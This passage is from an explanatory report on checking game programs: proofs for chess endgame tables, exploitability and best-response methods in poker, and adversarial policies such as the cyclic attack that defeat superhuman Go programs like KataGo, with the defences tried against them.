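- The program that handles the diagrams, BuDDy, must also be right. HOL4 accepts its calculations without deriving them from the rules of logic. Haworth calls such assumptions about the software inevitable.
- The compiler and the computer must work, and the reader must use the table for the question it answers.

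These are far fewer assumptions than an ordinary database requires. Most of them concern software that people also use for other purposes, so other users may notice a fault.

The method stopped at four pieces because the diagrams do not compress larger sets well enough. An alternative is to prove that the generating program is correct, so that every table it produces is correct too. Hurd and Haworth considered this the most promising approach for databases of realistic size, but too laborious for anything less than critical infrastructure. In 2023 *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* gave such a proof for a general generator and used the generator on a simple Roman board game in which three hunters try to surround a bear. The proof assumes that one standard data-storage component works properly. Its programmer doubted that the approach in its existing form would be practical for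 chess with more than four pieces.

### Chess databases in 2026

Proofs have not kept up with the databases that people use. Rocky64's *Eight-piece tablebases* names two sets of tables, Lomonosov and Syzygy, that cover every chess endgame with up to seven pieces, except for positions with castling. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, reported that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had completed the Syzygy set and given it away. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces.

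In February 2026 the chess website Lichess published a partial set of eight-piece tables that Bourzutschky had computed. Lichess' *Op1* gives their size as 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). They contain about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions, only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but cover roughly half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in practice. Lichess says that a full set is "not on the horizon", and ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* estimates that one would take up more than 700 terabytes.

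Bourzutschky chose the positions so that missing data could not cause errors. To build the table for king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, a program needs the results of 175 other eight-piece endgames, because each pawn can promote to any of four pieces. If it considered only promotion to a queen, it would need eight, but some of the results would be wrong. In every position of the published set, a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, and neither can promote until there is a capture. A capture leaves a seven-piece position, and the results for those are already available. If any other pawn promotes, the new position belongs to the same set because the facing pair is still there.

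For smaller endgames, researchers have had more than one calculation to compare. Haworth (2005) reported that Nalimov had finished the six-piece tables and that Bourzutschky had independently computed most of the same endgames. Two sets of seven-piece tables exist, so those can be compared too. The announcement of the eight-piece tables explains in detail how Bourzutschky generated them, but mentions no independent recalculation like the one that exposed the errors in Chinook's databases.

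## Calculating the worst possible opponent in poker

Corrections for luck such as AIVAT make a poker result more precise, but the result applies only to the opponents who played. A program could beat 33 professionals and still have a weakness that none of them found. Because poker researchers have the program's complete strategy, they can search for such weaknesses directly by calculating which opponent would win the most from it.

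### Best response and exploitability

The strategy that wins the most on average against a fixed strategy S is the best response to S. Let u(R, S) be the average amount per hand that a strategy R wins from S when the two alternate seats. The exploitability of S is the amount that its best response wins:

exploitability(S) = max u(R, S), taken over every possible strategy R.

A perfect strategy has an exploitability of 0, because no opponent can do better than break even against it. If S plays from only one seat, researchers subtract the amount the best opponent would win against perfect play in that seat.

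Moravčík and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show why a match can't replace this calculation. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss is worth −1.

| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | anything | 0 |
| Mostly rock | 80% | 10% | 10% | always paper | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |

These two strategies tie on average when they play each other, however long the match. An opponent who always plays paper breaks even against the balanced strategy but wins 0.7 points per game against the other strategy.

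In poker, the calculation has to allow for hidden cards. Suppose a program holds a high or a low card with equal probability, its opponent holds a middle card, and there are 2 chips in the pot. The program always bets 1 chip with the high card and bluffs 60% of the time with the low one. The opponent knows these percentages but not the card. A call loses 1 chip to the high card and wins 3 from the low one, so compared with folding it is worth

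0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.4 chips per deal.

The best response is therefore to call. If the program bluffed only 10% of the time, a call would be worth −0.35 and the best response would be to fold. To find the best response for a whole game, the computer starts at the end of each hand and works backwards, choosing the more valuable action for each set of cards the opponent could hold.

### An exact calculation for limit hold'em

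Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states. A computer examining three billion states per second would need ten years to calculate one best response. In 2011, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues cut the time to about a day with four changes to the method, described in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*.

Johanson and colleagues began by following only the bets and public cards, which a spectator could see. Each player may hold any of 1,326 pairs of private cards, and the ordinary method looks up the program's strategy again for every pair its opponent might have. But the program can't see its opponent's cards, so they don't affect how likely it is to take each action. The new method looks up these probabilities once and evaluates all the opponent's pairs together. The researchers estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

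The next change concerned the showdown, where the players compare hands. With five public cards on the table, 1,081 private pairs remain possible, and comparing every pair with every other takes more than a million steps. The new method sorts the pairs by strength. It then needs only the total probabilities that the program holds a weaker, equal or stronger pair, which it updates as it moves up the list. Two players can't hold the same card, so it subtracts the probabilities of pairs that share a card with the opponent's, then adds back the one pair it has subtracted twice. This version gives exactly the same answer and runs 7.7 times faster.

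Another way to reduce the work was to merge cases that differ only in suit. A two of hearts and a two of spades, for example, are equally useful until the public cards favour one suit. Merging such cases made the tree of public information 21.5 times smaller, but this works only if the program plays equivalent hands the same way.

Finally, the researchers split the tree into 24,570 parts that different processors could handle independently. Each part took about four and a half minutes, for a total of 76 processor-days, and 72 processors finished in just over a day.

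The researchers could check the method on very simple strategies, such as always folding, which loses 750 mbb per hand. For a player who always raises, the program calculated a loss of 3,698 mbb per hand, the same figure a poker forum member had calculated independently in 2007.

### Close matches and very different worst cases

Johanson and colleagues then measured programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the cooperation of the programs' developers. Rockhopper had finished first in the main limit hold'em event.

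| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb per hand) | Exploitability (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (main event) | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll event) | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Four programs came within 9 mbb of Rockhopper, the winner, and their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb. Rockhopper could lose more than twice as much as the safest program it had beaten. PULPO's developers had not aimed for low exploitability, and it won the bankroll event, which rewarded winning as much as possible from the whole field. Nobody could measure exploitability in a game of this size until 2011.

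For Polaris's 2008 match against professionals, its developers had trained some versions on altered payoffs to make them more aggressive. One version, called Orange, learned as if every win paid 7% extra. This should have made it easier to exploit in the real game, but under the new measurement its exploitability was 227 mbb, compared with 235 for the version trained on the correct payoffs. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may have hidden some of the errors that came from simplifying the game.

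### Better in training, worse in the real game

Limit hold'em was too large to solve directly, so developers solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical. They usually used counterfactual regret minimization, in which the program plays itself repeatedly, records how much better each alternative action would have done, and shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better. The average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium of the simplified game.

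Johanson and colleagues tracked two programs over billions of rounds of this training. Exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in real limit hold'em it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. They call this a form of overfitting, in which a program improves at its training task while getting worse at the task that matters. A developer who measured exploitability only in the simplified game would have missed the rise. Matches between successive versions might not have revealed it either, because both versions failed to distinguish the same hands and neither could exploit the other's mistakes.

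Making the simplified game larger was a more reliable way to improve a strategy. In a toy version of poker, researchers had found that distinguishing more hands could make a strategy much more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues looked for the same problem in limit hold'em, using four ways of grouping hands, and found that exploitability fell consistently as the simplified game grew.

### How Cepheus certified a near-solution

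In 2015 the University of Alberta's program Cepheus essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. Its strategy fills 11 terabytes and took more than 900 processor-years to compute, according to *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016). Its developers used a best-response calculation to show that even a perfect opponent could win almost nothing from it.

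No match could have established this, because its result would apply to only one opponent. Detecting an edge of 1 mbb would also take about 96 million hands, since a single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb. The best-response calculation covers every possible opponent. It also works no matter how the developers found the strategy, because a mistake in the training program that weakened the strategy would raise its measured exploitability. The developers only have to trust the rules and the program that calculates the best response.

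The result is weaker than the solution of checkers in one respect, because it only limits how much the strategy can lose on average.

### A cheaper opponent for no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any number of chips up to their whole stack, so a single decision may offer thousands of possible actions. The competition version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em, and nobody can calculate an exact best response.

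Lisý and Bowling instead built an opponent that looks only one action ahead. Their method, local best response, starts by assigning equal probability to every two-card hand the program could hold. Whenever the program acts, the method multiplies each hand's probability by the program's probability of taking that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the program raises 90% of the time with a pair of aces and 10% of the time with a weak hand, a raise multiplies the ratio of the aces' probability to the weak hand's by nine.

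The method then values each action on the assumption that nobody will bet again after it. Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling and w the chance of winning at the showdown. Folding is worth 0, and calling is worth

wP − (1 − w)c.

For a raise of a chips, let f be the chance that the program folds and w′ the chance of beating the hands with which it doesn't fold. The raise is worth

fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)].

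Suppose there are 10 chips in the pot, calling costs nothing, and w is 40%. Checking is worth 4 chips. A bet of 10 chips would make the program fold 60% of the time, but the bettor would win only 20% of the time when the program called. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 chips, so the method bluffs.

The method follows the rules and has no access to the program's cards, so its average winnings can't exceed those of the true best response. They are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error.

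Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. The matches among that year's top three were all decided by less than 24 mbb per hand. Local best response won about 4,020 mbb per hand from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1. Allowing for the margin of error, each of the four programs could lose at least 3,180 mbb per hand, more than four times what a player would lose by folding every hand. Act1 was less exploitable by this test, although Slumbot had beaten it in their match.

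Local best response won thousands of mbb from some programs even when it used only bet sizes they had trained on, so unfamiliar bets could not explain those losses. Lisý and Bowling attributed much of the loss to the programs' grouping of similar hands.

### When the test finds nothing

A lower bound can be far too low. Consider a player who always calls. The best response is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything with a better-than-even chance of winning. It does this on half the hands and wins three-quarters of those bets. With stacks of 200 big blinds, it gains

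0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

Local best response won only 34 mbb per hand because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two betting rounds, it won 49. Against the 2013 version of Hyperborean, waiting raised its winnings from 619 to 5,062.

A program called Full Cards distinguished every hand but had trained with only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. When play was restricted to those actions, local best response failed completely, losing 536 mbb even though an exact calculation put the program's exploitability at 90 mbb. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb, because Full Cards treated an unfamiliar bet size as one it had trained with.

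DeepStack's developers had good reason to run the same test. They had proved that the program's exploitability would be small if its neural network was accurate enough and the program spent enough time on each decision. But they let it consider only a few bet sizes so that it could play at human speed, and the proof no longer applied. The table gives the winnings that Moravčík and colleagues report for local best response, in mbb per hand.

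| Program | Fold or call only | Four actions, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slumbot | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 1,227 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 847 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 | 1,008 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 | −602 |

The test in the last column targets the betting round in which DeepStack depends most on its networks. Local best response lost there too, and the bet sizes that had worked against Full Cards did not help it against DeepStack. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacked the weaknesses of the earlier programs, but it doesn't measure DeepStack's exploitability, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the program flawless.

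### Training the opponent instead

Local best response also depends on rules of thumb that work only in poker. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues replaced these rules with learning. They kept one player's strategy fixed, which gave the other player an ordinary learning problem, and trained a neural network with search to win as much as possible from that opponent.

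In a simplified form of no-limit hold'em, the trained opponent won 98.9% of the possible amount from a player who chose at random, while local best response won 64.6%. Against a player who always called, the trained opponent won only 69%, while local best response won 99.1% because its assumption that nobody would bet again was correct. Training is also slow. In Leduc hold'em, the tiny research game, it took 150 seconds, while an exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second.

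The advantage is that the method can be used in other games, including chess and Go. Timbers and colleagues tried it on their own versions of AlphaZero. In chess, the learner beat a version from early in training but not the later ones. They think it had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against the later versions. The failure is weak evidence of safety, especially because the chess program was not very strong.

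In Go, the learner found a way to win however much search its opponent used, although it took longer when the opponent searched more. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The learner kept playing until the board was almost full, and the AlphaZero program then passed in a position that it rated with high confidence as a win but that the computer scored as a loss. Human players would have removed the stones that could not avoid capture and awarded AlphaZero the game, but the program's rating was still wrong under the scoring rules in use. A similar dispute over scoring arose when other researchers attacked KataGo.

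Exploitability itself is less informative in games like these. If a chess program always plays the same way, it gets the worst possible score as soon as there is one winning line against it, the same score as a program that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose looking at how much training the opponent needs before it starts to win.

Better methods have continued to raise the lower bounds in poker. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) compared three methods on a newer version of Slumbot. The trained opponent had won 1,259 mbb per hand, and local best response won 1,388. The paper's own method, which assumes skilled play beyond the point where its search stops, won 1,774. All three numbers can be correct because each is only a minimum for what the worst possible opponent could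 win. Searching further ahead doesn't always raise the minimum, since a method may exploit an early mistake and so miss a larger one later.

### Exploitability in 2025 and 2026

Exact calculation is now quick for moderately sized games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released programs that compute exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They used these programs to compare 7,000 training runs. Many researchers had dismissed general-purpose learning methods as unsuited to games with hidden information, partly because of results from matches and much smaller games. In these runs, the specialised methods did not outperform the general-purpose ones.

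For larger games, researchers still rely on matches or trained opponents. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures exact exploitability where the computer can search the whole game, and uses matches elsewhere. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), trained opponents won about 1 unit per round from an early version of a program for the bidding game Liar's Poker, but only about 0.25 from later versions. A better opponent might have won more from those later versions.

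In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained a no-limit program that roughly tied with Slumbot over 900,000 hands, winning 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb per hand. They also report a local best response value of −1,623 ± 159 but don't say whose winnings it represents. It is probably the program's own result, which would mean that a program about as strong as Slumbot could lose more than twice as much as a player who always folds.

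*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic et al., 2026) explains why even a match against a nearly perfect opponent can miss such faults. An equilibrium opponent punishes actions that a perfect player would never take, but not a player who chooses among sound actions in the wrong proportions, like the rock-paper-scissors player who mostly chooses rock. The benchmark tests language models against a strong poker program that plays close to equilibrium. The paper describes the models as "likely highly exploitable" because they vary their play too little, but the match scores don't measure how exploitable they are.

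More computation during play can also increase exploitability. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example in which two players secretly choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 point from the second if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads two-thirds of the time. If the first player recalculates during the game and assumes that the opponent has followed the equilibrium, heads is worth 2/3 × 1 and tails 1/3 × 2. The two look equally good, so the first player may choose tails every time, and then never scores against an opponent who always chooses heads. Safer methods, including DeepStack's, account for opponents who may not have followed the equilibrium.

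### Opponents who don't know the strategy

A best response requires the program's probabilities for every hand it could hold, and real opponents don't have them. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without the complete strategy would be unlikely to win the full 135 mbb per hand they calculated for the least exploitable program.

The professionals who beat Claudico won 91 mbb per hand. Local best response won more than 3,000 mbb per hand from each of the four programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, which, like Claudico, played from a solution to a simplified game. The comparison is rough because Claudico was not one of the four, but it suggests that experts find only a small part of what a calculated opponent can win. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) accordingly treats the best-response value as a ceiling and grades a program by the fraction of that value it wins.

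Acting on incomplete knowledge is also risky. Milec and colleagues warn that a best response can lose heavily if the opponent differs from the one it was built for. In the method they build on, the attacker hedges by assuming that the opponent follows the predicted strategy with a certain probability and otherwise plays as well as possible. In Leduc hold'em, their version could win more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable.

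High exploitability therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a program will lose to ordinary opponents, but low exploitability guarantees that no opponent can win much from the program on average. This guarantee matters most when opponents can study a program that doesn't change. Someone with a copy of the program can practise against it for millions of games, even without seeing a table of its probabilities. Libratus's developers repaired weaknesses overnight during its 2017 match, which gave the professionals less time to use what they had learned.

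## Training opponents to beat superhuman Go programs

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to calculate an exact best response to a Go program, so researchers look for the program's weaknesses by training an opponent against it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an adversary against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing well above any human's level, but novices can beat the adversary.

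In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Practising against a frozen copy

KataGo learned Go by playing itself, but Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, which they call the victim. They used only the adversary's moves as training data because they wanted it to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. In a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but while choosing a move it could run KataGo's neural network on any position and read the output. KataGo's weights are public, but the attack did not read them directly.

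The adversary needed this access for its search. A Go program ordinarily searches by using its own network to predict both players' moves. A beginner's network predicts KataGo's replies poorly, so the adversary's search takes those replies from KataGo's network instead. Suppose a plan works only if KataGo ignores a threat. An ordinary search would predict that KataGo answers the threat and reject the plan. If KataGo's network gives a 95% probability to a move elsewhere, the adversary's search follows that move 95% of the time and finds that the plan works.

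This method predicts KataGo's moves without running KataGo's search. A more accurate version runs the full search at each of KataGo's turns, but if KataGo uses 1,000 visits per move, the adversary needs about 1,000 times as much compute. Wang and colleagues mostly used the first method, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

The adversary's network started from random values, and a random player loses almost every game against KataGo, so the researchers trained it against increasingly strong versions. KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary could begin against a weak early network and move on to a stronger one once it won more than a set share of its games, usually 50% or 75%. For the later attack, the researchers also gradually raised the victim's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

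Wang and colleagues looked for an adversary that would beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats those amateurs. An adversary that won by playing better Go than KataGo would reveal little about KataGo's weaknesses.

### Winning by passing

The researchers measured computing in GPU-days, or days of running one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. KataGo's strongest network at the time had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days to train. The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of that, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the network when it played without search. KataGo without search plays about as well as a weak professional.

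The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was so dominant that a human would have considered those stones dead. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer scoring rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so the scattered stones cancelled much of KataGo's territory while the adversary's corner counted in full. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

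Under human scoring, KataGo would have won, as AlphaZero would have in the attack by Timbers and colleagues, so some people suspected that KataGo was only following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that it had trained under the computer rules used in these games at least as often as under any others. KataGo made a mistake by those rules, but a little search prevented it. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% when the adversary used a version of its search that takes more compute. When KataGo used 32 visits, the adversary could no longer exploit it, and KataGo needs about 128 to play better than any human.

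The researchers then patched KataGo by hand so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory that the opponent could not possibly take. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch made KataGo about 30 Elo weaker, judging by its 456 wins in 1,000 games against the unpatched version without search.

The patch also introduced a new fault. Sometimes neither player wants to move in part of the board, because whoever plays there first loses stones. KataGo would normally pass in such a standoff, but the patched version had to play and lost its stones. The researchers trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random values, and it learned to set up these standoffs.

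### The ring of stones

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got an adversary with a completely different strategy. It led KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured the group. They call this the cyclic attack. Training the adversary took about a million games and 2,223 GPU-days, which is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Adversary's wins |
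|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,007 of 1,052 |
| 4,096 | unpatched | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | unpatched | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | unpatched | 36 of 50 |

After 1,048 wins without a loss, the true win rate is very likely above 99.7%. The results at a million visits and more are less precise, and the last has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. To finish these games in reasonable time, the researchers also spread KataGo's search over 1,024 parallel threads, which makes it somewhat weaker for a given number of visits. Even so, 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

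In a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring, and from move 74 the adversary gradually surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a person with only a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

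Ordinary players could again judge KataGo's moves in these positions. Nobody had known to examine such positions, because these rings of stones are rare in normal play. KataGo's training games did little to reveal the weakness, since both players shared it.

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspects that the network counts the ring's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In his account, the network has no way to detect when the information has gone all the way round, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly and evaluates the ring as safe. When the researchers broke the ring by changing a single stone, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the change didn't affect which groups could survive or what the best move was. They also found a few parts of the network's 26th layer that responded very differently to intact and broken rings. These results support the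 idea that the ring itself causes the error, but not necessarily Wu's explanation of how.

More search helped KataGo against an earlier version of the adversary. A Go expert on the team chose ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing mistake after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The final adversary had trained against much deeper searches, and its traps took more moves to complete. The researchers took five positions in which KataGo had made a losing mistake against it with a million visits, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion.

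### Other programs and a human attacker

The researchers also tried the adversary against two other superhuman programs without retraining it, so its search still predicted KataGo's moves. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Both win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

The attack worked better when a person adapted it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat almost anyone. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

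Pelrine's method was to build a small group for the program to surround, loosely surround the resulting ring, and make its capture certain before the program reacts. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable, and the last two are closed-source. An attacker can therefore find a weakness in a program anyone can download and use it against one they can't inspect.

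### KataGo's own defence

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of the games began from positions in which the attack was under way. Wu had spent hours choosing these positions and adding variations, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties.

Training on the adversary's positions helped KataGo defend against that adversary. By May 2023, the adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer networks. It won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000, again by capturing rings of stones, though in a different part of the board. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

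The defence had increased the compute needed for new attacks. Wang and colleagues guessed from the trend in their results that a win rate above 90% at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days. They thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo take too much compute to exploit.

### Three defences against new attackers

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested Wu's approach further, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, published at the AAAI conference in 2025. They wanted a program that avoids mistakes a human could easily correct, takes substantial resources to attack, and can overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

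The researchers express the computing used to train an attacker as a percentage of the computing used to train the victim. Anyone with 100% could train an equally strong program and win half the games by ordinary play, so an attack is efficient only if it uses much less. The table's percentages include the computing used to train any earlier adversary from which the attacker started. Tseng and colleagues put the original attack at 10% instead of 14% because they estimate that KataGo's training took more computing.

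| Victim | Attack | Attacker's computing | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
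| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | final round's cyclic | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds of defence | final round's cyclic | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | "atari" (cyclic) | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | "stalling" (cyclic) | 9% | 512 | 91% |
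| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack against KataGo's December 2023 network relies on Go's superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position, rather than on a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It would normally take one stone back at once, making the exchange harmless, but the adversary has arranged the board so that the rule forbids this. One of the adversary's groups that had seemed dead then survives. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. But the rule rarely matters in ordinary games, which may be why training had not corrected the mistake.

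The network used 512 visits in that test, well above the 64 or so it needs to outplay any human. But the gift attack's win rate drops sharply when the network uses more than about 1,000 visits.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older adversary against the May network. After 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train that network, the adversary won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits with a larger, oblong ring.

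**Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The second approach automated this contest. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, as long as it searched a little. It was about 107 Elo weaker than the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, but still far above human level.

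The ninth adversary, which KataGo had not yet trained against, beat it in 90% of games. Tseng and colleagues give no number of visits for this figure, and the win rates at 4,096 and 65,536 visits are much lower. The attacker's training compute, 26% of the victim's, includes all the earlier rounds. The ninth round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, under 4% of the victim's total, but an outsider would not have had the intermediate versions of KataGo to train against.

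Two further adversaries trained directly against the final KataGo, as an outsider could. The "atari" adversary leaves many of its own stones where KataGo could capture them at once, and wins when KataGo connects two parts of its ring instead. The "stalling" adversary passes for its first few moves, and the researchers could not fully explain why in their commentary, *Iterated adversarial training*. Both won most of their games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore given KataGo some protection against new attackers, at least when it searched more. Longer training might still have produced a stronger attack, since the original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

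Finding attacks was the expensive part. Over the nine rounds, the researchers spent 5,114 GPU-days on the adversaries and only 282 on the defence.

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. That fits Wu's explanation of the ring error. Tseng and colleagues instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that at 65,536 visits it is slightly stronger than the best human.

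The original adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retraining used about 73% as much computing as the victim's training. In total, the attacker used far more computing than the victim, which had trained only briefly. The attack showed that a program can misjudge rings of stones even without a convolutional network. On an 11 × 11 board, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning in a position that Black was winning. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

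Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore such positions. They did not test this directly, and a deeper transformer might behave differently.

Pelrine also reproduced attacks from this study by hand. Beating the December 2023 network at 512 visits with one of the cyclic attacks took more than 20 attempts. The larger ring worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The gift attack succeeded only when KataGo did not search, and failed at 256 visits and above.

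### How far the results depend on the set-up

All these adversaries trained against a program that did not change. A developer who keeps updating a program can defeat each known attack, as Wu did. But each published network stays fixed, and retraining an adversary has so far taken less compute than training the network it attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program during an attack, but they did not test any.

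Training also requires a huge number of queries to the victim's network, which a company could refuse to answer. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) criticises the method's reliance on computationally intensive tree search and proposes a faster way to look for weaknesses without training an adversary. These demands matter less once someone has found the attack, because a person can copy it from game records.

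The cyclic adversary played over 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. Yet it won 973 of 1,000 games against a superhuman KataGo, which by the Elo formula puts it 623 points above that program. No single rating can describe both results, and a developer who chose test opponents by their general strength would never have chosen this one.

Every attack does worse when the victim searches more, and some nearly stop working at 4,096 visits, which is the best argument that the danger is limited. But the strongest cyclic attacks still win often at 65,536 visits, far more search than KataGo needs to beat any human. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so these win rates may not apply to other games.

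### Go programs since 2024

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 paper, presents ResTNet, a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Its win rate against a set of KataGo networks was 60.9%, compared with 53.6% without the transformer layers, and the paper reports that ResTNet also handles ring-shaped groups. Tseng and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work as more robust but still vulnerable on a set of positions from the original attack. A fixed set of positions is also an easier test than a new adversary. KataGo's 2023 networks coped with the known attack but still lost to a retrained adversary.

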